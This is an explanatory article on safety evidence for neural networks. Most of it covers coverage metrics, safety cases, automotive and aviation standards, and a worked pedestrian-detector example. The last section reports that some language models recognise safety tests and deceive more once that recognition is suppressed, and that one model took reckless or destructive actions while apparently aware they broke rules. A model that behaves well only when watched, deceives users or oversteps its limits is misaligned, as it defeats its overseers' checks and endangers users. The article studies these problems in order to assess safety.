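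Huang and colleagues conclude that internal features predict errors most reliably when the model uses them to produce its answer. However, some features in early layers strongly influenced the answer but predicted mistakes poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly whether or not it goes wrong later.

These results are consistent with the theorem that unlabelled data alone cannot reveal accuracy in a new domain. Huang and colleagues changed only things that should not affect the right answer, such as the currency sign or the wording, which is the kind of assumption about the shift that the theorem requires. They tested on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but the model was right on 91% of the price questions in the new currency, so a larger share of the alarms would be false in ordinary use. Each prediction takes several extra runs of the model.

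The main limitation is that someone has to know how the model solves the task. For the multiple-choice questions, which range from abstract algebra to international law, Huang and colleagues knew only how the model handles the format, and the improvement over the model's own confidence was small. They suggest that the method could suit medical records if the model fills in references to structured patient data, because the fixed structure would supply part of the mechanism.

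## How the evidence fits into a safety argument

Engineers use a safety case to connect separate results, such as a coverage score, a feature map's dependence on legs and a monitor's error rate, to a claim about safety. They often draw the safety case as a tree with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the ends of the branches. Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing these trees, also has symbols for assumptions and for context, such as the definition of the operating domain.

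### Six points that need justification

Burton and colleagues published a safety argument pattern in 2019 whose top claim is that a trained network meets its safety requirements, to a required level of performance, in a defined environment. The requirements for their example, a pedestrian detector, use letters instead of numbers for all the limits, such as the permitted rate of missed people, so the example shows the form of an argument but not whether any detector would pass.

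The pattern marks six points where the developer has to add a confidence argument. At these points the developer must justify that:

1. the assumptions about the operating domain and the connected components are valid;
2. the performance requirements are strict enough for the safety of the whole system;
3. the training process and the type of network lead to a function that meets the requirements;
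4. the training data are sufficient for this;
5. the test data are sufficient to support the performance claim;
6. the measurements made with the test data are sufficient to support it.

Two of the four questions about a measurement, whether the sample can expose faults and whether it is representative, belong to point 5. The other two, relevance to performance and extrapolation to the whole domain, belong to point 6. A coverage score could be used at point 5 to describe how varied the test data are, or at point 6 as a proxy for performance itself, which is a much bolder use.

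Burton and colleagues applied the four questions to ordinary test datasets and to the region verification of Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, which searches for misclassifications around a single image:

| Question | Test dataset | Region verification |
|---|---|---|
| Can it find faults? | It gives an overall view of performance, but may not reveal a systematic problem such as undue focus on the lower body. It is poor at finding robustness faults. | It targets faults caused by small alterations of a kind specified in advance. |
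| Is it relevant to performance? | A failed test directly indicates a weakness on realistic input, but the place of use may differ from the place where the data came from. | The link between the settings of the analysis and overall performance is unclear. |
| Is the sample representative? | It probably shares the training data's biases, and even a sample that matches the domain may lack rare, critical cases. | The search of each region is exhaustive, but the result depends on which images the tester starts from. |
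| Does the result extrapolate? | The size and make-up of the dataset limit what one can claim. | They found no clear method for extrapolating. |

They conclude that existing methods provide "evidence of only limited value" for a safety case. They hope that a combination of methods, including feature-map analysis and deliberate fault injection, may be convincing, but they do not construct one. They do not rate neuron coverage. It would probably rate lower on relevance than a test dataset, because a failed test shows that the network gave a wrong answer, whereas an inactive neuron may not indicate any weakness.

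### What later frameworks do with coverage

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, starts from the chain that leads from an insufficiency to a wrong output and then to a failure. Evidence can address this chain in four ways:

- direct measurement of the system's failure rate;
- evaluation of the network's insufficiencies, for example with robustness tests;
- operation-time measures, such as runtime monitors and comparison with other sensors;
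- design-time measures, such as better training data or a narrower operating domain.

Burton expects that none of these will usually be enough alone. To combine them, the developer sets two targets for every relevant property k of the network:

measured value of k ≥ target for k, and share of errors of type k caught in operation ≥ required share for k

If the network meets all the targets, the developer infers that the failure rate is acceptably low. This inference is inductive. Burton calls it a "leap of faith" and wants the evidence to make that leap as small as possible.

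Burton puts white-box coverage and feature-map analysis in the second category, under introspective measures, but warns that they may not measure properties that lead to errors. They may still increase confidence in other analyses. One suggested use is a heatmap that helps explain why the network failed on particular inputs.

The paper's worked example, a table of errors in pedestrian recognition, does not use neuron coverage. It uses "coverage" in two other senses. Domain coverage is how many of the relevant operating conditions the data include, and diagnostic coverage is the share of errors that the operation-time measures catch. For pedestrians whom the network misses because it generalises poorly, the proposed measures are a balanced training set, judged by domain coverage, and comparison with other sensor data, judged by diagnostic coverage. Readers of a safety case should therefore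 check which kind of coverage is meant.

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* gives structural coverage a small role in its safety argument. Its argument tree has claims about the specification, the data, the design, the measured performance and the period of operation. In one sentence under measured performance, the paper allows testers to judge whether their tests are adequate by structural coverage (citing Sun and colleagues) and by coverage of the input space. It does not specify what score would be adequate or what a high score would justify.

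Most of the article concerns the uncertainty left in each claim, which it sorts with a four-level scale:

1. chance variation in the world;
2. statistical error, which a confidence interval can express;
3. doubt about whether the evidence is complete and valid for the claim;
4. doubt about how the parts of the system and its surroundings are related.

A robustness measurement can have a narrow confidence interval, and so do well on the first two levels, even if nobody can show how it relates to the safety claim. This applies even more to neuron coverage. Running the same images through the same network with the same settings will give the same 92%, so nearly all the uncertainty is at levels 3 and 4, and measuring coverage more precisely doesn't reduce it.

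For pedestrian recognition, the article rates the definition of a pedestrian as a source of severe uncertainty and possibly ignorance. One proposed remedy is to require the system to detect every obstacle, human or not. Monitors for unfamiliar inputs raise several doubts: developers cannot define "unfamiliar" precisely, such inputs are too rare to measure the monitor's effectiveness well, and it is unclear how many failures these inputs cause. To address these doubts, the article suggests dedicated tests, partly with synthetic images, and experiments to measure how often unfamiliar inputs lead to errors.

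### A worked argument for partly hidden pedestrians

Suppose a system for city streets may miss at most 2% of partly hidden pedestrians within 50 metres. A person counts as missed if the system produces neither a box nor an alarm in time to brake. Three narrower claims support this one:

- Data claim: the test images contain the kinds of hiding that occur in use, in similar proportions.
- Weakness claim: no common kind of hiding makes the detector much worse.
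- Monitor claim: when the detector misses someone, the monitor usually raises an alarm.

All the figures in this example are invented.

**A failure rate on representative tests.** The tester draws 1,000 partly hidden pedestrians at random from separate journeys, and the detector misses 12. The miss rate is 1.2%, with a 95% upper bound of about 1.9%, so the detector meets the limit even without a monitor. This supports the top claim directly, but the inference depends on the data claim, because the bound holds only if future pedestrians come from the same mix. The result does not support the weakness claim, since the 12 misses may be scattered or may all have one cause.

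**A coverage score.** The same 1,000 images activate 92% of the detector's neurons. This score does not by itself support the data claim, because 1,000 images of fully visible people might score just as high. A visible person has a head, shoulders and legs, and can activate the neurons for all of them. A score of 30% would be more informative, because it would cast doubt on the data claim and give the tester a reason to look for missing conditions. The high score would support the data claim only if inactive neurons corresponded to missing kinds of hiding, or if test suites with higher coverage exposed more misses. The first assumption is untested, and experiments have not found a dependable relation between coverage and the number of misses exposed. Deleting the score from the safety case would therefore not change the support for the top claim.

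A feature map that stops responding when something covers the lower body, as in the 2019 masking experiment, supports none of the claims and casts doubt on the weakness claim. It points to a weakness only if the detector relies on that map and no other maps compensate. The tester can check this by splitting the existing results according to whether both legs were hidden. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 people had both legs hidden, and 9 of the 12 misses were among them. The miss rate is then 15% for this group and 0.3% for everyone else.

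The weakness claim is now false, and the evidence against it is the split test results, no longer the map. The top claim survives only while hidden legs are rare. In a district with cars parked along every kerb, 30% of partly hidden pedestrians might have hidden legs:

0.30 × 15% + 0.70 × 0.3% ≈ 4.7%

With 60 people in the group, its true miss rate could be between about 7% and 27%, but even 7% would put the total above the limit. The feature map was useful because it showed the tester which split to make, though the split would have been worth making even if no map had responded to legs.

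**A monitor with a measured miss rate.** In separate tests, a monitor caught 70% of the detector's misses and let 30% through. If the same holds in the new district, the share of people whom the whole system misses is

4.7% × 0.30 ≈ 1.4%

This supports the monitor claim and brings the system back under the limit. The inference assumes that the monitor catches the same share of every kind of miss. If the developers measured the 70% mainly in fog and darkness, and the monitor catches only 20% of the misses caused by hidden legs, about 3.7% of people remain undetected. Hidden legs could well be a hard case for the monitor, because a person behind a parked car may leave every activation within its usual range. Such misses also tend to last, since a parked car can hide someone's legs for many frames in a row. Burton notes that later processing can filter out scattered errors but has more trouble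 with consecutive ones. A monitor's error rates can also undermine the safety case's claim that the car doesn't brake without cause.

### Published safety cases

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) present a complete safety case for its machine-learning component and release the code and data. They followed AMLAS, a University of York process that prescribes 34 pieces of evidence and documentation. To keep the task manageable, they restricted the operating domain to rural roads in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

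Neuron coverage appears only in their review of related work, where they mention DeepXplore and DeepTest. They neither use it nor argue against it. Their evidence consists of checks on the dataset, tests by engineers who had no part in developing the network, separate results for groups such as children and running people, and simulated drives.

For the drives, they used a different kind of coverage. They divided the conditions into classes, such as the pedestrian's appearance, speed and walking direction, which gave 2,430 combinations, and chose 25 scenarios that are supposed to include every pair of classes at least once. This is the same idea as combinatorial coverage of neurons, but the units are conditions a person can name, so anyone can check the claim. The claim does not hold up, because six appearances and five walking directions make 30 pairs and each scenario can include only one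 of them. That makes 25 scenarios too few unless some pairs are impossible. For example, the construction worker never starts in the middle of the road, although other figures do.

SMIRK also shows that adding a monitor to meet one safety requirement can worsen performance on another. Within 80 metres, the detector alone produced 0.21 false boxes per 100 images, above the limit of 0.1. Borg and colleagues added an anomaly detector, a second network that examines the pixels around each box and rejects objects unlike the training data. It reduced false boxes to 0.015 per 100 images. Within 50 metres, however, the share of missed pedestrians rose from 0.18% to 3.2%, still below the limit of 7%. The anomaly detector rejected about nine correct detections for every false box it removed. Some of the false boxes were around children whom the detector had found but outlined badly.

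Of the 2,762 extra misses, all within 50 metres, 2,546 were images of the construction worker, the only man among the three figures in the verification data. Each figure appeared in the same set of scenarios, so about a third of the 92,592 images at this distance show the worker. The complete system missed him in roughly 8% of the worker's images, which is over the 7% limit, although the average across all three figures meets it. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for children, whom they considered the most troublesome group, and found a miss rate of only 0.81%. The simulated drives did not reveal the problem either, because the system braked in all four that featured the worker.

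Another requirement allows at most 1% of five-image sequences to contain more than one miss. The table of results applies a limit of 3%, so the complete system's score of 2.3% meets the limit in the table but not the one in the requirement. Readers can find such discrepancies only because Borg and colleagues published so much detail. Although most of the figures are for a simulated car, they show that a safety case can contain evidence against one of its own claims, and that a breakdown by group can reveal more than a coverage criterion.

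The safety case's "occluded" group contains only people whose bounding box touches the edge of the image, because the operating domain has no objects to hide behind. The safety case therefore provides no evidence about people behind parked cars, and doesn't need to within that domain. The system found 84% of the people in this group without the anomaly detector and 78% with it.

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) presents another safety argument, for object detection in automated valet parking. The data must have correct labels, represent the target domain and provide sufficient coverage for training, validation and testing, so coverage is again a property of the data.

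Some systems allow a much stronger argument. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a way to certify a neural network against a set of reference lookup tables. The developer divides the input space into discrete points, compares the network's answer with the tables at every point, and stores all the deviations. The developer therefore does not have to extrapolate within that discretised space, and needs neither a coverage criterion nor a statistical bound. The method requires a known correct answer for every point and few enough points to check them all, and camera images meet neither condition.

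### Whether weak evidence adds up

Many safety engineers accept that each piece of evidence about a neural network is weak and expect the combination to be stronger. Burton argues that results in one category of evidence can strengthen the assumptions in another. Zhao and colleagues agree with earlier work that a credible safety case needs several kinds of evidence. The hidden-pedestrian example supports this view up to a point, because the failure rate, the feature map and the monitor could not replace one another. The failure rate did not show that the misses were concentrated, the feature map gave an indication of where to look, and the monitor offered a way to reduce the harm.

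It is different when several pieces of evidence are meant to support the same claim. Suppose a tester thinks a detector is as likely as not to depend on legs. Three methods each detect such a dependence half the time and never raise a false alarm, and all three find nothing. The probability that the dependence exists is then:

| Relation between the methods | After one clean result | After three |
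|---|---|---|
| They miss different cases, independently | 33% | 11% |
| They all miss the same cases | 33% | 33% |

A high neuron coverage score would barely lower the probability that the weakness exists, since the score hardly depends on whether it does. Weak evidence can add up, but only if each piece has some bearing on the claim and the pieces do not all fail together.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a 2026 paper on AI systems that act in the physical world, makes the second condition explicit. It warns against pooling evidence without considering dependence, common causes of failure and mismatched limits of validity. For example, if an image collection contains no wheelchairs, a test set drawn from it, the coverage score and a search of the feature maps all have the same blind spot. A runtime monitor might do better, since a wheelchair could produce unfamiliar activations.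 Limits of validity are mismatched if, for example, the failure rate comes from Munich in summer and the monitor's error rate from synthetic fog, in which case there may be no street where both figures apply.

Dependence matters just as much for components that back each other up. Zhao and colleagues point out that a hard case for one component is likely to be hard for the other, and they regard dividing a safety target between two such components as an open problem. Suppose a camera and a second sensor each miss 2% of pedestrians. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person in 0.04% of cases. But suppose all the misses occur in the most difficult 5% of situations, where each sensor independently misses 40% of people:

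0.05 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.8%

The combined miss rate is 20 times higher, although neither sensor has become worse. The same calculation applies to a detector and its monitor, especially if the monitor reads the detector's own feature maps.

Some researchers try to quantify confidence in the whole argument. In the valet-parking argument, confidence values are computed from a formal description of the claims and evidence. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* cautions that such methods need reliable confidence values for the individual parts, which are partly a matter of judgement. An engineer who enters "80%" for a coverage report still has to judge what the report shows.

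The warning about shared blind spots is more convincing than the case for combining evidence when the evidence comes from one dataset or one set of activations, as it often does here. Combining evidence is justified when the developer can name, for each piece, a fault that it would reveal and the others would miss. Developers can do this for a split by body part and for a monitor with error rates for each kind of miss, but it is difficult for neuron coverage. Although Zhao and colleagues list coverage-guided testing as a possible source of prior confidence in a network, they describe linking such activities quantitatively to the failure rate as an open challenge. Without that link, a coverage score can document how testers built their suite, but no safety claim should depend on it.

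## What standards, regulators and AI developers ask for

Standards for ordinary software commonly require developers to report code coverage, and the kind required depends on how much harm a fault could do. In 2018 it seemed possible that neuron coverage would serve the same purpose for neural networks. The European aviation regulator has since chosen a different approach, and ISO, the international standards body, mentions neuron coverage mainly as an option.

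### Code coverage by level of risk

ISO 26262 is the main standard for faults in a car's electronics and software. It sorts safety requirements into four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. The level depends on how often the dangerous situation arises, how well the driver can control it, and how severe the harm could be (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019, *Safely Entering the Deep*).

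The level determines how strongly the standard recommends each kind of code coverage. The standard highly recommends statement coverage for levels A and B, and branch coverage for levels B, C and D, according to *Statement Coverage* and *Decision Branch Coverage*, two guides from Qt, which makes testing tools. It also highly recommends MC/DC for level D, according to Synopsys, another toolmaker. DO-178C, aviation's software guidance, has a similar scheme, but its most critical level is A. Under DO-178C, developers must achieve branch coverage at levels A and B, and MC/DC at level A.

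*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) quotes the coverage requirement from the 2011 edition of ISO 26262. Under this requirement, developers measure coverage to judge whether the tests are complete and to show that the software does nothing unintended. The requirement sets no minimum percentage, but if coverage is too low, the developer must add tests or justify the gap.

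This works because a programmer can read the lines that the tests missed. Those lines may be leftover code that can be deleted, or they may handle a case the testers forgot. A developer can learn much less from an inactive neuron, because usually nobody can tell what it is for.

### Adapting ISO 26262 to neural networks

Salay and Czarnecki went through the software part of ISO 26262 requirement by requirement to see what would still apply to machine learning. They identified two main obstacles: nobody can write a complete specification for a task such as recognising pedestrians, and people cannot interpret a network's weights. To estimate the damage, they calculated what share of the standard's recommended methods remains usable:

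score = total weight of usable methods / total weight of all methods

A highly recommended method has a weight of 2, and a recommended method has a weight of 1. The table shows the averages over the four integrity levels. Verification here means checking a design or program directly, for example by inspection or static analysis.

| Situation | Verification methods | Testing methods |
|---|---|---|
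| No specification, but people can interpret the program | 50% | 52% |
| Full specification, but nobody can interpret the program | 26% | 97% |

A pedestrian detector has both problems, so it is worse off than either row suggests. Salay and Czarnecki apparently counted structural coverage as usable for an uninterpretable network, since excluding it would have brought the figure below 97%.

They judged statement, branch and MC/DC coverage "not directly applicable" to machine learning, but thought similar metrics could serve the same purpose. For neural networks, they pointed to neuron coverage and the MC/DC-style criteria of Sun and colleagues. Their revised requirement keeps the original wording and adds that any test written to raise coverage must meet the requirements for the dataset. This restriction is useful because it would exclude images that activate new neurons but could never come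 from a car's camera.

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* interprets the proposal as a way to match criteria for networks to integrity levels, as statement coverage and MC/DC are matched to levels for code. The revised requirement does not assign any network criterion to a level, and it is hard to see what evidence would justify assigning, for example, neuron coverage to level A and sign-sign coverage to level D. Sign-sign coverage is the stricter criterion, but that does not show that meeting it makes a missed pedestrian less likely. Salay and Czarnecki wrote in August 2018, before most of the experiments comparing coverage with failures.

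Their report treats coverage of the input domain separately. Developers have to check that the dataset requirements cover this domain adequately, partly to make up for the missing specification. A high neuron coverage score would not satisfy that requirement.

Two of their other proposals are closer to feature-map analysis. Developers would have to examine why the network passed or failed its tests, because a right answer for the wrong reason is a form of unintended behaviour. They would also have to show that every feature the network uses has a causal connection to the correct answer. A network could not use an image's average pixel value to detect pedestrians, even if it correlated with their presence in the data. A pedestrian's legs would presumably pass this check, so a developer would still need to test what happens when such a feature is out of sight.

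Borg, Englund and colleagues were less hopeful about adapting the standard, writing that source code reviews and exhaustive coverage testing do not apply to deep networks. After workshops with experts from the Swedish car industry, they recommended simulated tests of the whole system and "safety cages", which supervise a network while in use.

### Current standards for vehicles and testing

Salay and Czarnecki also examined a 2018 draft of ISO 21448, the standard on hazards from poor perception. The draft addressed these hazards through hazard analysis, driving scenarios and tests of the whole vehicle, but had no software development requirements comparable to those in ISO 26262. The edition published in 2022 is organised around triggering conditions, such as glare or unusual clothing, which testers can look for without examining neurons.

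ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (first edition, 2024), describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to build a convincing safety claim. According to its scope statement, it doesn't focus on the details of particular methods, such as deep neural networks. A required level of neuron coverage would not fit that scope. The contents list includes clauses on data, on metrics and thresholds, and on examples of development measures, and neuron coverage could still appear among those examples. ISO sells the full text and offers only an abstract and a sample for free.

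Neuron coverage appears most clearly in ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a technical report on testing AI systems first published in 2020. Technical reports offer information and guidance, so compliance is voluntary. The report's contents list includes six measures (neuron, threshold, sign change, value change, sign-sign and layer coverage) and a section on how effective they are. In *ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 on testing AI/ML software*, the Johner Institute criticises parts of the report as superficial and finds no clear reason why it limits white-box testing to neural networks.

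In its summary, ISO describes the main challenge of testing AI systems as the "test oracle problem", the difficulty of knowing what the right result would be. The coverage measures don't help solve it, because they don't measure whether the network's answers are right.

The newer ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (first edition, November 2025), is a technical specification, so it contains requirements. It takes a risk-based approach, in which testers identify a system's risks and choose suitable techniques for them. A tester who wanted to use neuron coverage would therefore have to name a risk that it helps to detect. The final draft's contents list includes a section of about two pages called "Specialist test coverage measures". ISO sells this text too, and it is unclear from the heading whether the measures concern neurons, data or both.

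Developers following AMLAS, the process used for the SMIRK safety case, work from the system's safety requirements through data, training and verification to deployment. SMIRK's developers reported no neuron coverage, so they, at least, did not think AMLAS required it.

### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published much more detailed guidance, and anyone can read it. The second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning dates from March 2024. It applies to systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and excludes networks that continue to learn in use. Several of its objectives concern untested inputs:

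- The developer should state a limit on how much worse the network may perform in operation than during development, and check this limit with test data.
- Tests should check the network against its requirements, and an analysis should confirm that the tests cover all of them.
- The network's output should remain stable under small disturbances, such as sensor noise, throughout the operating domain, including at its edges.
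- The network should be robust in adverse conditions such as snow and fog. The tests should also include adversarial inputs and inputs from outside the operating domain.

The word "coverage" here refers to requirements and the operating domain. None of the paper's objectives LM-01 to LM-15, which run from the design of the model to the verification of training, mentions coverage of neurons. The test data must also have no data point in common with the training data. *Verifiable ODD Coverage in AI-Based Systems* (2026) describes the definition and verification of the operating domain as a critical requirement of EASA's guidance. (ODD stands for "operational design domain".)

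The first objective in the list is the most direct answer to the problem of untested inputs. Let G be the gap between the error rate in operation and the error rate during development. The developer has to show that

P(G < ε) > 1 − δ

where ε is the largest acceptable gap and δ is a small probability that the guarantee fails. EASA gives a classic formula for such a limit:

G < √[(d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

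Here n is the number of training examples, and d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how many different patterns a type of network could learn. If d is 1 million, which would be modest for an image network, and δ is 5%, the formula allows a gap of 23 percentage points with 100 million training images. Reducing the gap to one percentage point would take about 125 billion images.

EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for large networks unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of training data. It mentions an alternative that does not depend on the network's complexity but needs a large separate test set. This is similar to bounding a failure rate with random tests from the operating domain.

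Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at three aerospace companies, compare the European and American approaches in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. They argue that structural coverage loses its value for networks because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test can reach 100%. This is right about the code that runs a network but too strong for neuron coverage with a threshold, which stayed low for ten inputs in the DeepXplore experiments. A better objection is that neuron coverage has no dependable connection with failures, even when the threshold is high.

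Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept only applications whose machine-learning parts contain no items at levels A or B. DO-178C requires branch coverage of ordinary software only at these two levels, so for now nobody has to agree on an equivalent for networks in these applications.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to work from individual applications. In an early case, Collins Aerospace proposed a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, who can ignore it. Collins documented the network's design and operating domain, its training data and process, and test results against its requirements. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how such evidence could show compliance. The case is a useful precedent for documenting training and testing. But the function is at level D, where DO-178C requires no structural coverage even for ordinary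 code, so the case offers little guidance on what could replace MC/DC in a flight-critical system.

Feature analysis is somewhat better accepted than neuron coverage in European aviation. EASA expects developers to be able to explain a network's behaviour to engineers, and Bezzecchi and colleagues mention heatmaps as one technique for vision systems. A heatmap can help meet this requirement, but it doesn't replace the tests. Where developers can't fully understand the network, they have to add other safety measures.

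EASA's research on how developers could meet its objectives had similar priorities. The project summary lists the representativeness of data, guarantees of generalisation, and the robustness of models as the main subjects. In November 2025 the agency began to turn its guidance into formal rules by proposing detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

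### Internal evidence about language models

Developers of large language models publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities and the safety tests run on it. Anthropic has included analysis of its Claude models' internals in several of these cards. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, has a section on how the model's internal representations changed during training and on whether the model represents a situation as a test.

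Safety tests are supposed to predict how a model behaves in ordinary use, so it matters whether the model recognises that it is being tested. If it behaves well only when it recognises a test, a good score is misleading, however varied the tests are. Asking the model whether it noticed is not enough, since it may not say so. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic's researchers look for activations associated with being under evaluation, suppress them while the model runs, and check whether its behaviour changes.

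Suppose a model deceives a user in 10 of 1,000 test conversations, and in 60 of 1,000 once researchers suppress the activations thought to represent recognising a test. The original 1% then probably underestimates how often the model deceives users in ordinary use. But suppression might also impair the model in other ways, so the researchers should suppress unrelated features by the same amount for comparison. If the model's behaviour doesn't change, it may not depend on recognising tests, or the researchers may have suppressed the wrong activations.

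In early 2026, Anthropic repeated such experiments for Claude Opus 4.6 on a wider range of tests, including deception, flattery and knowledge of biology. In the card, Anthropic describes the methods as tentative, writing that it "experimented with" sparse autoencoder features and other techniques as practical tools for its assessment. For Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, suppression increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in any earlier Claude model. This internal experiment cast doubt on reassuring test results but did not settle how Anthropic should respond. Anthropic called the finding moderately concerning but released the model.

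Anthropic also looks for warning signs in records of training. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, another model from April 2026, describes large-scale monitoring of activations during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and gave its features labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "security bypass". They then used gradients to estimate which features influenced the model's actions.

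In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic applies internal evidence to one kind of failure, in which the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic reports that its interpretability analyses indicate the model was aware that these actions were transgressive. If so, the failures did not come from ignorance of the rules, and explaining the rules more clearly might not prevent them. However, an active feature alone does not show awareness, because the feature might respond to any text about breaking rules. Showing that the feature's activity affects what the model does next would be stronger evidence. Anthropic also says that its behavioural evidence is limited because the model often recognises evaluations and does not always say so.

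*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside analysis, argues that some of the card's conclusions are more confident than its methods warrant. It argues that Anthropic underestimates how often the model recognises a test, and that reading the model's written reasoning misses anything the model doesn't write down. The evaluators were also mostly models of the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The analysis does not conclude that the model is unsafe.

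### Reasons to trust untested behaviour

These bodies and companies accept quite different grounds for trusting a system on inputs that nobody has tried:

| Setting | Main grounds for trust | Role of internal evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, ordinary software | Development as rigorous as the level of risk demands | Code coverage reveals gaps in the tests |
| EASA's concept paper | Representative data, a limit on the loss of performance, and tests across the operating domain | Helps to explain the network's behaviour |
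| The FAA and Collins | A defined domain, documented training, test results, and a pilot who makes the decision | No stated role beyond a description of the network |
| Anthropic's system cards | Tests of the model's behaviour in many situations | Checks whether the tests are misleading, and looks for warning signs |

Much of the difference comes from the operating domain. An aircraft maker can specify the runways, weather and camera angles a network is meant for, and collect test data from all of them. The developer of a general-purpose language model cannot write a comparable list, because users can type almost anything. Internal analysis is more attractive for these models because it might reveal a tendency that would also appear in conversations unlike any of the tests.

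An aircraft maker also has to convince a regulator that its evidence meets stated objectives, whereas Anthropic chooses the methods for its system cards, decides how much a worrying result matters, and writes the conclusion itself. Its monitoring also depends on which concepts the researchers thought to look for. To use a clean result as evidence of safety, a developer would need to measure how often the monitoring detects planted faults, as Denain and Steinhardt did for visualisations.
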